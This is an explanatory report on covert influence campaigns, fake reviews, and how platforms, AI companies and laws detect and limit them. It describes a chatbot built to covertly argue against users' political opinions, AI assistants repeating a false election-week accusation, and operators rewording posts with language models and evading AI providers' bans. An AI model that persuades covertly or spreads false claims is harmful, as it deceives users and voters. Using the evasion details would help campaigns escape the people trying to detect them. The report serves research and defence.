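Learning that a claim is false does not always undo its effect. *Responses to digital disinformation as part of hybrid threats*, a systematic review, describes experiments by Emily Thorson in which people's attitudes still reflected a false claim after they had recognised that it was false. She calls these lingering effects "belief echoes". Exposing a persona may therefore not remove all of its influence.

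Personas can also influence readers through likes and shares. Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, explains in *Full Spectrum Propaganda Explained*, from Georgetown's McCourt School, that fake likes and shares make a position look more popular than it is. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested something similar on a news website in 2013 by giving randomly chosen comments a single positive vote as soon as they appeared. The next reader was 32 per cent more likely to vote for such a comment, and its final score was 25 per cent higher on average. When comments started with a negative vote instead, other readers' votes offset it. The experiment measured engagement and did not test whether anyone came to agree with the comments.

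### Why effects shrink outside experiments

The participants in Zerback's experiment had agreed to read what the researchers showed them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared that kind of attention with ordinary chatbot use. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot they had built. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

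| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. In the first row, the open conversation had about ten times the effect. The 1-point change in the second row is too small to distinguish from chance.

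The main difficulty was finding an opening. The chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4 per cent of conversations. Four in ten users never encountered it, although the researchers had added an economics story and suggested topics to encourage the subject. But rarity does not explain everything. Being in the hidden-persuasion group raised the share of people who heard the argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those who heard it because of the experiment was about:

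0.034 ÷ 0.51 = 0.07 standard deviations

That is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, probably because a passing remark is less convincing than a sustained argument. Users of the persuasive chatbot were also slightly more likely to find it biased and less willing to recommend it.

These results do not transfer exactly to personas on social networks. The participants were paid to keep using the chatbot, while a persona has to keep its audience without paying them. But a persona can post about politics all day, without waiting for someone to mention the economy.

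*How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports a different field experiment, which suggests that gradual influence can change people's views. Americans followed left-leaning creators during the 2024 election campaign, including some who seldom discussed politics. Followers of those creators did not regard the content as political, but their policy views still moved to the left. The creators were real people whom viewers could come to know and like over months. The Internet Research Agency tried to build similar trust with its nonpolitical posts.

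### How fake reviews affect sales

Researchers have found clearer effects in online shopping. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio studied Amazon's market for fake reviews in a 2022 article. Sellers recruited people in private Facebook groups to buy a product, post a five-star review and then collect a refund. The researchers found about 1,500 products that sellers were promoting this way and tracked their ratings and sales ranks.

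Ratings and the number of reviews rose for a short time after sellers began buying reviews. Sales also rose, but this could be because sellers who buy reviews also advertise more. To separate the two effects, the researchers used a brief period in which Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. They compared products whose fake reviews were deleted with products whose reviews stayed up, and concluded that the reviews themselves had a large effect on sales.

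The study also found that after sellers stopped buying reviews, their products' average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for new products. Many later customers were dissatisfied, which is evidence against a defense some sellers might offer, that they buy reviews only to get a good product noticed.

Akesson and colleagues (2023) tested the harm to buyers directly. About 10,000 people in Britain visited a copy of Amazon's website and chose one of five equally priced products, one better than the rest and one worse. Participants who saw fake praise for the worst product were more likely to choose it. Early results published by the consumer organisation Which? in 2020 showed that fake reviews could more than double the share of shoppers who chose that product. The researchers estimated that shoppers lost about 12 cents for every dollar they spent.

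Advice helped more here than in the astroturfing experiment. Shoppers who had learned how to recognise fake reviews lost 44 per cent less, or about 7 cents per dollar. A shopper who distrusts a review can immediately compare four other products, but a reader who distrusts a comment about Russian foreign policy may have no quick way to check it.

These effects are easier to detect in shopping than in voting. A shopper often reads reviews minutes before paying, so little else can influence the purchase, while a voter may see a persona's post in May and vote in November, after thousands of other messages. Researchers can also track sales through the ranks Amazon publishes, but because ballots are secret, they usually have to trust what voters tell them.

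Shoppers also tend to have weaker opinions about an unfamiliar kettle than voters have about a presidential candidate. Michael Luca's research on Seattle restaurants supports this explanation. The review site Yelp rounds ratings to the nearest half star, so Luca could compare restaurants with almost identical true ratings but different displayed ones. An extra star raised revenue by 5 to 9 per cent. The increase came entirely from independent restaurants, not from chains, which customers already knew.

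A small effect is also worth more to a seller than to most political sponsors. If fake reviews persuade one more visitor in a hundred to buy, the seller makes money from each extra sale, whereas persuading one more voter in a hundred helps a political sponsor only if the election is close.

### Has a fake letter changed an official decision?

Fabricated letters have caused officials to act in small matters. Raphael Golb's emails prompted responses from Duke and New York University, and a Peruvian school reportedly held an event because Russian operators sent it fake instructions. In each case, a specific message reached someone who could act on it and had little reason to doubt it.

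It is much harder to show that faked public support has changed public policy. The Federal Communications Commission's chairman had proposed to repeal net neutrality before the fake comments arrived. New Orleans councillors knew about the paid actors when they fined Entergy, but the power plant still opened, so the actors were probably not the council's main reason for supporting it. The office of Utah's attorney general said Microsoft's letters did not change his mind, though few officials would admit to being fooled.

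The disputed comments against southern California's plan to phase out gas appliances are a more plausible case of influence, because the regulator rejected the plan by seven votes to five, and one switched vote would have produced a tie. But members might have opposed the plan because of its cost to households or because they had heard from real opponents. To show that the comments mattered, an investigator would need evidence such as an email in which a member cited them as a reason for voting no.

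Kreps and Kriner tested an earlier stage of the process in a field experiment published in 2023. They sent about 32,000 emails from supposed constituents to more than 7,000 American state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails and GPT-3 wrote the rest. Legislators were only about 2 percentage points less likely to answer GPT-3's emails than the students'. The experiment shows that legislators' offices will spend time on invented constituents, but not that any legislator voted differently as a result.

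The best-known foreign example concerns military aid to Ukraine. In late 2023, a Russian campaign that Microsoft calls Storm-1516 spread a false story that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had bought two yachts. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman, linked to the story and called the aid "the most corrupt money scheme of any foreign war". But she already opposed the aid, and Congress approved about $61 billion of it in April 2024. There is no good evidence that the story changed a vote.

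### The dispute over impact

DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that it is still uncertain whether they influence public opinion. Many campaigns have gone almost unnoticed. CFR found, for example, that the fake Burke Institute's posts reached few people. Thomas Rid, who studies disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, told Lawfare that widespread fear of influence operations encourages more governments and contractors to run them. If so, the size of the industry is poor evidence that the campaigns work.

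*State-sponsored agenda setting* (Warren, Linvill and Saucier, 2026) argues that researchers have often measured the wrong thing, because a campaign may aim to change what people talk about, whether or not it changes what they think. The paper follows 11 false stories from the Storm-1516 campaign about luxuries that Zelenskyy or his wife had supposedly bought. The operators planted each story online and paid real influencers to spread it until other people repeated it without knowing where it came from.

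The stories were unusually easy to trace. For example, hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before one story claimed that his wife had gone on a jewellery spree, so the researchers could track it by counting posts on X that contained both words. They compared the number of posts in the week of each story's release with the numbers in the four weeks before it.

| Share of activity about Zelenskyy | Before the story | First week | Second week |
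|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on X with the story's keywords | Under 0.1% | About 7.6% | About 1% |
| Posts on X implying that he was corrupt | 10% | 17% | Back to normal |
| Google searches with the story's keywords | About 0.1% | About 5% | About 2.5% |

Linvill said in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) that any marketing company would celebrate such a share of the conversation. Fact-checkers had rebutted nearly every story, often quickly, but posts supporting the corruption claims outnumbered posts rebutting them by more than 27 to 1.

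These effects on engagement were large but brief. Over the 18 months, the stories raised the share of posts about Zelenskyy that mentioned corruption by about a tenth, or roughly one extra post in every hundred. Someone who searched for the Bugatti he had supposedly bought may have been checking the claim. The researchers also studied only 11 stories, all on one subject, of at least 65 that investigators have attributed to the campaign in that period. Stories that attracted no attention are less likely to have been identified.

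Warren and colleagues raise another objection that applies to Eady's study of 2016. Someone who never received a Russian tweet might still have heard the same claim from a friend or a television presenter. Comparing people who received the tweets with people who did not would then miss part of the effect, because the campaign would have influenced both groups. The objection is fair, but the missing effect could still be small.

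A false story can matter without persuading voters if politicians mistake the attention it gets for public opinion. Earlier research found that American legislators tend to take up subjects that their supporters are already discussing on Twitter. A congressman who sees hundreds of posts about Zelenskyy's yachts might conclude that his voters care about corruption in Ukraine, even if few of them believe the story. Some politicians also spread such stories. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance repeated one, and that Storm-1516 was producing them twice as fast in early 2026 as a year before.

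AI chatbots can also repeat false stories. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. A voter who ignored the video might trust the same claims from a chatbot. The repetition is evidence that the claims spread further, but nobody knows how many votes they affected.

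Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. If a campaign targets one person in a thousand, a survey of 1,496 people will probably include only one or two targets. Such a survey would miss any effect on a dissident such as Jie Lijian, whom Chinese operators falsely declared dead. To measure that effect, researchers have to study the targets themselves.

A campaign may also damage trust because people believe it worked. Eady and colleagues suggest that Russia's 2016 campaign may have had its largest effect this way, by leading Americans to doubt their elections. Sceptics and their critics can agree on this danger. Warren and colleagues also warn that exaggerating foreign influence can help the people behind it.

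An episode in October 2026 shows how easily the exaggeration happens. After Ukrainian drones struck data centres of the Russian technology company Yandex, people on X claimed that Russian-run accounts supporting Trump, Germany's AfD and Britain's Reform UK had fallen silent. Six of these posts received a total of 6.3 million views. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* traced the claim to a chart that mostly showed Yandex's search engine indexing fewer web pages. Accounts in AfD-related communities published 40,365 posts on the Sunday after the strikes began, 4 per cent fewer than a week earlier and well within the normal range. Millions of people may have seen a claim that their political opponents were Russian bots, although most of those opponents were still posting as usual.

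## How are hidden campaigns found and limited?

To find a hidden campaign, investigators get better evidence from checking whether supposedly separate people act independently than from judging accounts by their opinions. Opinions are unreliable evidence because a hidden campaign usually says things that many real people also say. The people who claimed in October 2026 that Russian bots had fallen silent were judging accounts this way.

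### Traces of a common organiser

Investigators look for accounts that repeatedly match in timing, wording and links, and in infrastructure such as web servers. Two accounts may post the same sentence in the same minute by chance, but if they do it every day, somebody is probably running both or giving them both the text. Anyone can study public posts, but usually only the platform can see which devices and internet addresses an account uses.

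In *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022) tested whether the copying they had found among South Korea's intelligence agents would also reveal campaigns elsewhere. They expected it would, because paid staff everywhere are tempted to save effort. Real activists also copy each other, but they respond to friends at different times and change the wording.

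The researchers took the campaigns that Twitter had made public by February 2021, added the Korean one, and concentrated on the 33 with at least 50,000 tweets. They linked two accounts if both posted the same message within a minute, or if they retweeted the same message within a minute of each other at least ten times. On average, this method found 74 per cent of a campaign's accounts. Accounts in many campaigns also posted mostly during office hours and much less on local days off. A genuine German campaign, in which people encouraged each other to get vaccinated against Covid-19, showed about as little coordination as a random sample of users.

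In the Internet Research Agency's American campaign, the method found more than 80 per cent of the accounts and wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of comparable users. The effect of that error rate depends on how rare campaign accounts are:

share of flagged accounts that belong to the campaign = correct flags ÷ (correct flags + false flags)

| Accounts checked | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
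|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 campaign accounts and 1,000 ordinary ones | 800 | 10 | 99% |
| 1,000 campaign accounts and 999,000 ordinary ones | 800 | 9,990 | 7% |

The second row is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true proportion on any platform. The error rate could also be higher there, because each user could coincidentally match far more people. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate an account, but not enough to justify removing it.

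Schoch and colleagues also acknowledge that Twitter may have found these campaigns by methods similar to theirs. If so, the data would be missing campaigns that left none of the traces those methods detect. The Korean case is a useful check because the account names came from the agents' laptops.

Other tests have been less encouraging. Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, compared several methods on 32 campaigns. Their score combines the share of campaign accounts a method finds with the share of its flagged accounts that belong to a campaign, and a perfect score is 1. Matching retweets averaged 0.53, matching hashtags 0.56 and matching timing 0.76. The researchers' own method, which measures how each account's behaviour changes over time, averaged 0.88, but it was trained on accounts already labelled.

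Given one campaign account and one ordinary account, the best method in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026) would rate the campaign account as more suspicious about three times in four, averaged over nine operations. Random guessing would be right half the time. Results varied widely between operations, and some leave few signs of coordination. *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning* found that accounts in Chinese and Iranian campaigns identified in 2019 rarely shared the same links at nearly the same time, although accounts in later campaigns from both countries did.

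### When a model rewords every message

Coordinated accounts can still be detected when a language model gives each one its own wording. Ariyarathne and colleagues also tested the standard methods on 1,140 automated accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts promoting cryptocurrency scams and other harmful content. The methods that match accounts by retweets and by timing both scored 0.99, because the accounts promoted the same posts and were active at different hours from human users.

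For a harder test, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, collected posts from 195 public channels on the messaging service Telegram, mostly from the months around the Iran–Israel war of June 2025. They then added campaigns that a language model wrote about fictional events, so they knew exactly which channels belonged to a campaign. They posted none of these campaigns on Telegram.

Searching for identical text found every copied campaign, but did no better than guessing when a model had reworded each message. Methods based on timing and links also worked only if the campaign had the trait they measured. Comparing the meaning of posts worked much better, even when half of a campaign's channels wrote in Russian and half in English. It found every campaign that repeated its message often. When a campaign repeated its message less, at most one of the ten channels it ranked most suspicious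 belonged to the campaign.

Meaning is a useful clue only while ordinary people write differently from each other. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis replaced the real channels with simulated ones run by a language model, the ordinary channels became about 40 times more alike and every detection method failed. Real users who let a model write their posts may gradually cause the same problem. In the simulation, some ordinary channels also repeated the campaign's story, and the software mistook several for members of the campaign.

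Many real operators still don't vary their text. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) looked only for identical or nearly identical posts on X, and found 734,173 coordinated Chinese-language accounts with 495 million posts between May 2024 and March 2026. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) states that every covert network it describes used generative AI in some form, and that investigators still found them through behaviour, technical clues and connections between accounts. This is good evidence that AI-assisted campaigns can be caught, but Meta cannot report the ones it missed.

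Ordinary users can't be expected to detect hidden campaigns themselves. Vassar and colleagues ran a competition in which Australian students spent four weeks building bots, and the students were no more confident of recognising a bot afterwards than before.

### Real people who look like a campaign

Friends, fans and party members share many of the same posts without anyone organising them. *Structure and Context of Retweet Coordination in the 2022 U.S. Midterm Elections* (Axelrod et al., 2025) describes this as the central difficulty in detecting coordination, because people who simply agree can behave as much alike as people following orders.

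Software that searches for hidden campaigns can easily mislead an investigator. It often looks for a dense cluster, a group of accounts that act together more than the rest. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) examined 26 known operations and calculated when a campaign would be too small or too faint to find. In one set of six such cases, the software found a statistically significant cluster every time, but no cluster matched the real operation better than chance. A dense cluster is therefore not evidence of a hidden campaign.

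Combining several kinds of evidence makes coordinated accounts easier to detect. If a group coordinates equally strongly in *M* independent ways, such as through links, hashtags and replies, a test that combines them can detect a signal √*M* times weaker than a test of one alone, so four kinds would reveal a signal half as strong. The gain was smaller in practice, because a typical pair of accounts overlapped in only one or two ways.

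False accusations can also fall unevenly on political groups. Antonakaki and Ioannidis set their meaning-based method to catch 80 per cent of the channels in one infrequent campaign, and it wrongly flagged about 17 per cent of ordinary channels. It flagged 27 per cent of ordinary channels aligned with Iran and its allies, 2 per cent of Palestinian and Arab ones, and no Israeli ones. A method based on shared words showed almost the opposite pattern during the war, flagging five of the eight Israeli channels. The groups are too small for precise rates, but channels that relay the same news agencies or official statements were clearly at greater risk. A platform that removed accounts on this evidence alone would silence some political communities more than others.

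### Why platforms judge conduct

Facebook's *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) explained that most content in manipulation campaigns "isn't provably false" and would be acceptable from authentic users. The company's current rule, Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior*, applies "agnostic of content or ideology". It forbids people to use fake accounts or pages to mislead others about who they are or where they come from. Meta calls this coordinated inauthentic behaviour when the operation is sophisticated, false identities are central to it, and its operators try to evade detection or appear authentic. An earlier definition covered only networks that mainly sought to manipulate public debate. The current one doesn't have that limit, so it could also cover a network that sells a product.

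Under a rule about conduct, Meta doesn't have to decide whether a persona is right about Armenian politics, and the rule applies to American operators as well as Russian ones. The First Amendment restricts governments, not companies, so Meta can also ban false identities that an American state would have to tolerate. When a campaign has drawn in real communities, Meta says it may remove the operators and leave uninvolved people alone.

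The rule does little about sponsors who pay real people to speak under their own names. Outsiders also have trouble checking Meta's decisions, because much of the evidence is private account data. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* estimated that about one in ten removals was a mistake. That figure covers every kind of content, so the error rate for hidden campaigns could be higher or lower.

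Meta tries to remove each network all at once so that its operators find it harder to return. Meta's *Security* page reports more than 200 disruptions since 2017, including some that targeted spies and groups that organise harassment. But the company concedes in its 2026 threat report that "disruption displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them". Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign, disappeared from Meta's services for over a month early that year, then returned to target Hungary before its election.

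### Fewer investigators since 2025

The US government has given up much of its work to find and limit hidden foreign campaigns. According to CNN (2026), the Trump administration shut down centres at the FBI, the State Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that had helped warn the public about foreign influence. Just Security says the law forbids formally closing the centre at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence until 2028, but argues that the cuts have crippled it. CBS News reported that within a month the government dismissed or put on leave at least a dozen people who worked on foreign interference at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect elections.

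The stated aims of the order disbanding the FBI's task force were to "free resources to address more pressing priorities" and prevent "weaponization" (NPR, 2025). Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, closed his department's office in April 2025 and accused its predecessor of censoring Americans. The predecessor's officials denied this, and Defense One (2025) found no evidence for the accusation. Official complaints do pose a real danger, because a company may feel obliged to remove lawful posts in response. But governments can also uncover things that companies cannot. Twitter said that law enforcement had supplied some of the information behind its removals, and the Justice Department traced early Doppelganger websites to ANO Dialog, the organisation behind the persona "Ani".

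Platforms have become less open too. Twitter stopped publishing the data that Schoch's team relied on after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. Meta's threat reports went from quarterly to twice-yearly after May 2025, according to a list of its publications. In April 2025 Meta also ended its American fact-checking programme, which judged whether claims were true, but its separate work against covert networks continued.

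### X's country labels

In November 2025 X began showing the country or region where each account appeared to be based. Users quickly found popular accounts that presented themselves as patriotic Americans but seemed to operate from Eastern Europe, Nigeria or Bangladesh. One of them, MAGA Nation, had almost 400,000 followers. Outside researchers had seldom been able to get such clues about an account's location.

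The label was also sometimes wrong. It listed one Palestinian journalist as being in Poland, and he responded with a video of himself in Gaza. Travel and software that reroutes a user's internet connection can both cause the label to show the wrong country. X soon withdrew a separate label showing where an account had been created, because the information was unreliable for some older accounts.

Even an accurate country label doesn't reveal an account's sponsor. Someone in Bangladesh who posts about American politics may be working for a government or may want a share of X's advertising revenue. The label also puts honest pseudonymous users at risk, since knowing a dissident's country may help the police narrow their search. X lets people show a broader region instead, which protects them but makes the label less informative.

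### What AI companies can do

OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models for covert influence operations. They can refuse requests, ban accounts and warn other companies.

AI companies can also see evidence that never reaches a social network. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), some operators gave Claude nearly identical standing instructions in hundreds of sessions. Anthropic could see these shared instructions, while a reader would see only differently worded posts. After banning an operator, the company builds automated checks for similar behaviour and shares details such as the addresses of fake news sites. Meta publishes comparable details for outside researchers.

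Operators may get around a ban. Anthropic found that operators disguised their locations, switched accounts and reached Claude through other companies' services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that others use several models. Some run an open model, which needs no account.

These checks also affect honest customers, because a company has to examine what its customers write to find the few running campaigns. It may also wrongly refuse an election candidate's staff who want fifty versions of a message for ordinary reasons.

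### Laws that require a label

Lawmakers have mostly tried to make artificial speakers identify themselves. These laws, X's country labels and proposed proofs of personhood each reveal something different.

| Measure | What it reveals | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| X's country label | Where an account appears to be based | Who pays, and how many accounts one person runs |
| California's bot law | That an account is automated | Who pays, and any persona run by hand |
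| EU AI Act | That a chatbot is software, or that certain content is artificial | Who pays, and how many people agree |
| New York's law on synthetic performers | That a performer in an advertisement is artificial | Whether written reviews are real |
| Proof of personhood | That a real person holds the account | Who pays, and who wrote the post |

California's law, which took effect in July 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead Californians about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into buying something or to influence their vote. An operator can comply by clearly disclosing that the account is a bot. The law defines a bot as an account whose posts or actions are all or nearly all automated, so it probably doesn't cover an employee who personally posts a model's text. It also doesn't cover fake letters to a regulator, because they concern neither a sale nor an election.

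These limits partly reflect concern for free speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to an early version of the bill that would have required platforms to investigate accounts that users reported as bots. A pseudonymous person falsely reported by opponents might then have had to give up their anonymity to prove they were human. Legislators removed that requirement.

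Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to make sure that people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. Organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. They must also disclose when text that informs the public about matters of public interest is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Under a compromise that EU negotiators reached in May 2026, companies with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add these marks.

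The act should make honest companies' chatbots easier to recognise. It will do less against people who already hide their identity, since someone who invents a journalist is unlikely to label the journalist's articles. Ordinary editing can also remove a mark from text. If readers come to expect labels, they may trust an unlabelled fake more.

New York's law applies only to advertising. Since June 2026, it has required anyone who produces an advertisement and knows that it contains a synthetic performer to disclose this conspicuously. A synthetic performer is a computer-generated figure that looks like a human performer but is not recognisable as any real one. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. If a sunscreen company used an image generator to make a video of its fictional aunt, it would have to label her, but the law would not cover her written blog.

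New York's requirement is the easiest of the three to defend on free-speech grounds, because American courts let governments require advertisers to disclose uncontroversial facts. Its weakness is that viewers who learn from the label that the aunt is artificial may still believe that real customers had the experience she describes.

### Proving that an account belongs to a person

In 2024 Adler and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities, proposed "personhood credentials". A government or another trusted organisation would check that someone was a real person and give them one digital credential. The holder could then use cryptography to prove to a website that they had a credential without revealing their name. The website could limit each credential to one account, and two websites could not compare records to find out that they shared a user.

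In principle, limiting each person's credential to one account per site would protect pseudonyms while making sock puppets harder to create. A whistleblower could keep a false name, but an operator who wanted fifty accounts on one site would need fifty people's credentials. The limit would address how many people are speaking, which most disclosure laws don't cover.

The main difficulty with credentials that prove a user is a real person is deciding whom to trust to issue them. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, scans people's irises to make sure nobody registers twice. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting this data in the country while officials examined complaints. A government that issued credentials could deny them to its critics, and people without identity documents might be unable to get one. If websites required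 a credential to post, those people could not post there.

Poor people might also rent out their credentials, or employers might demand to use their workers' credentials. A credential shows that a person holds an account, but that person may be posting text written by a client or a language model. The government workers in Zhanggong who posted cheerful comments were real people, so they would all have qualified for credentials.
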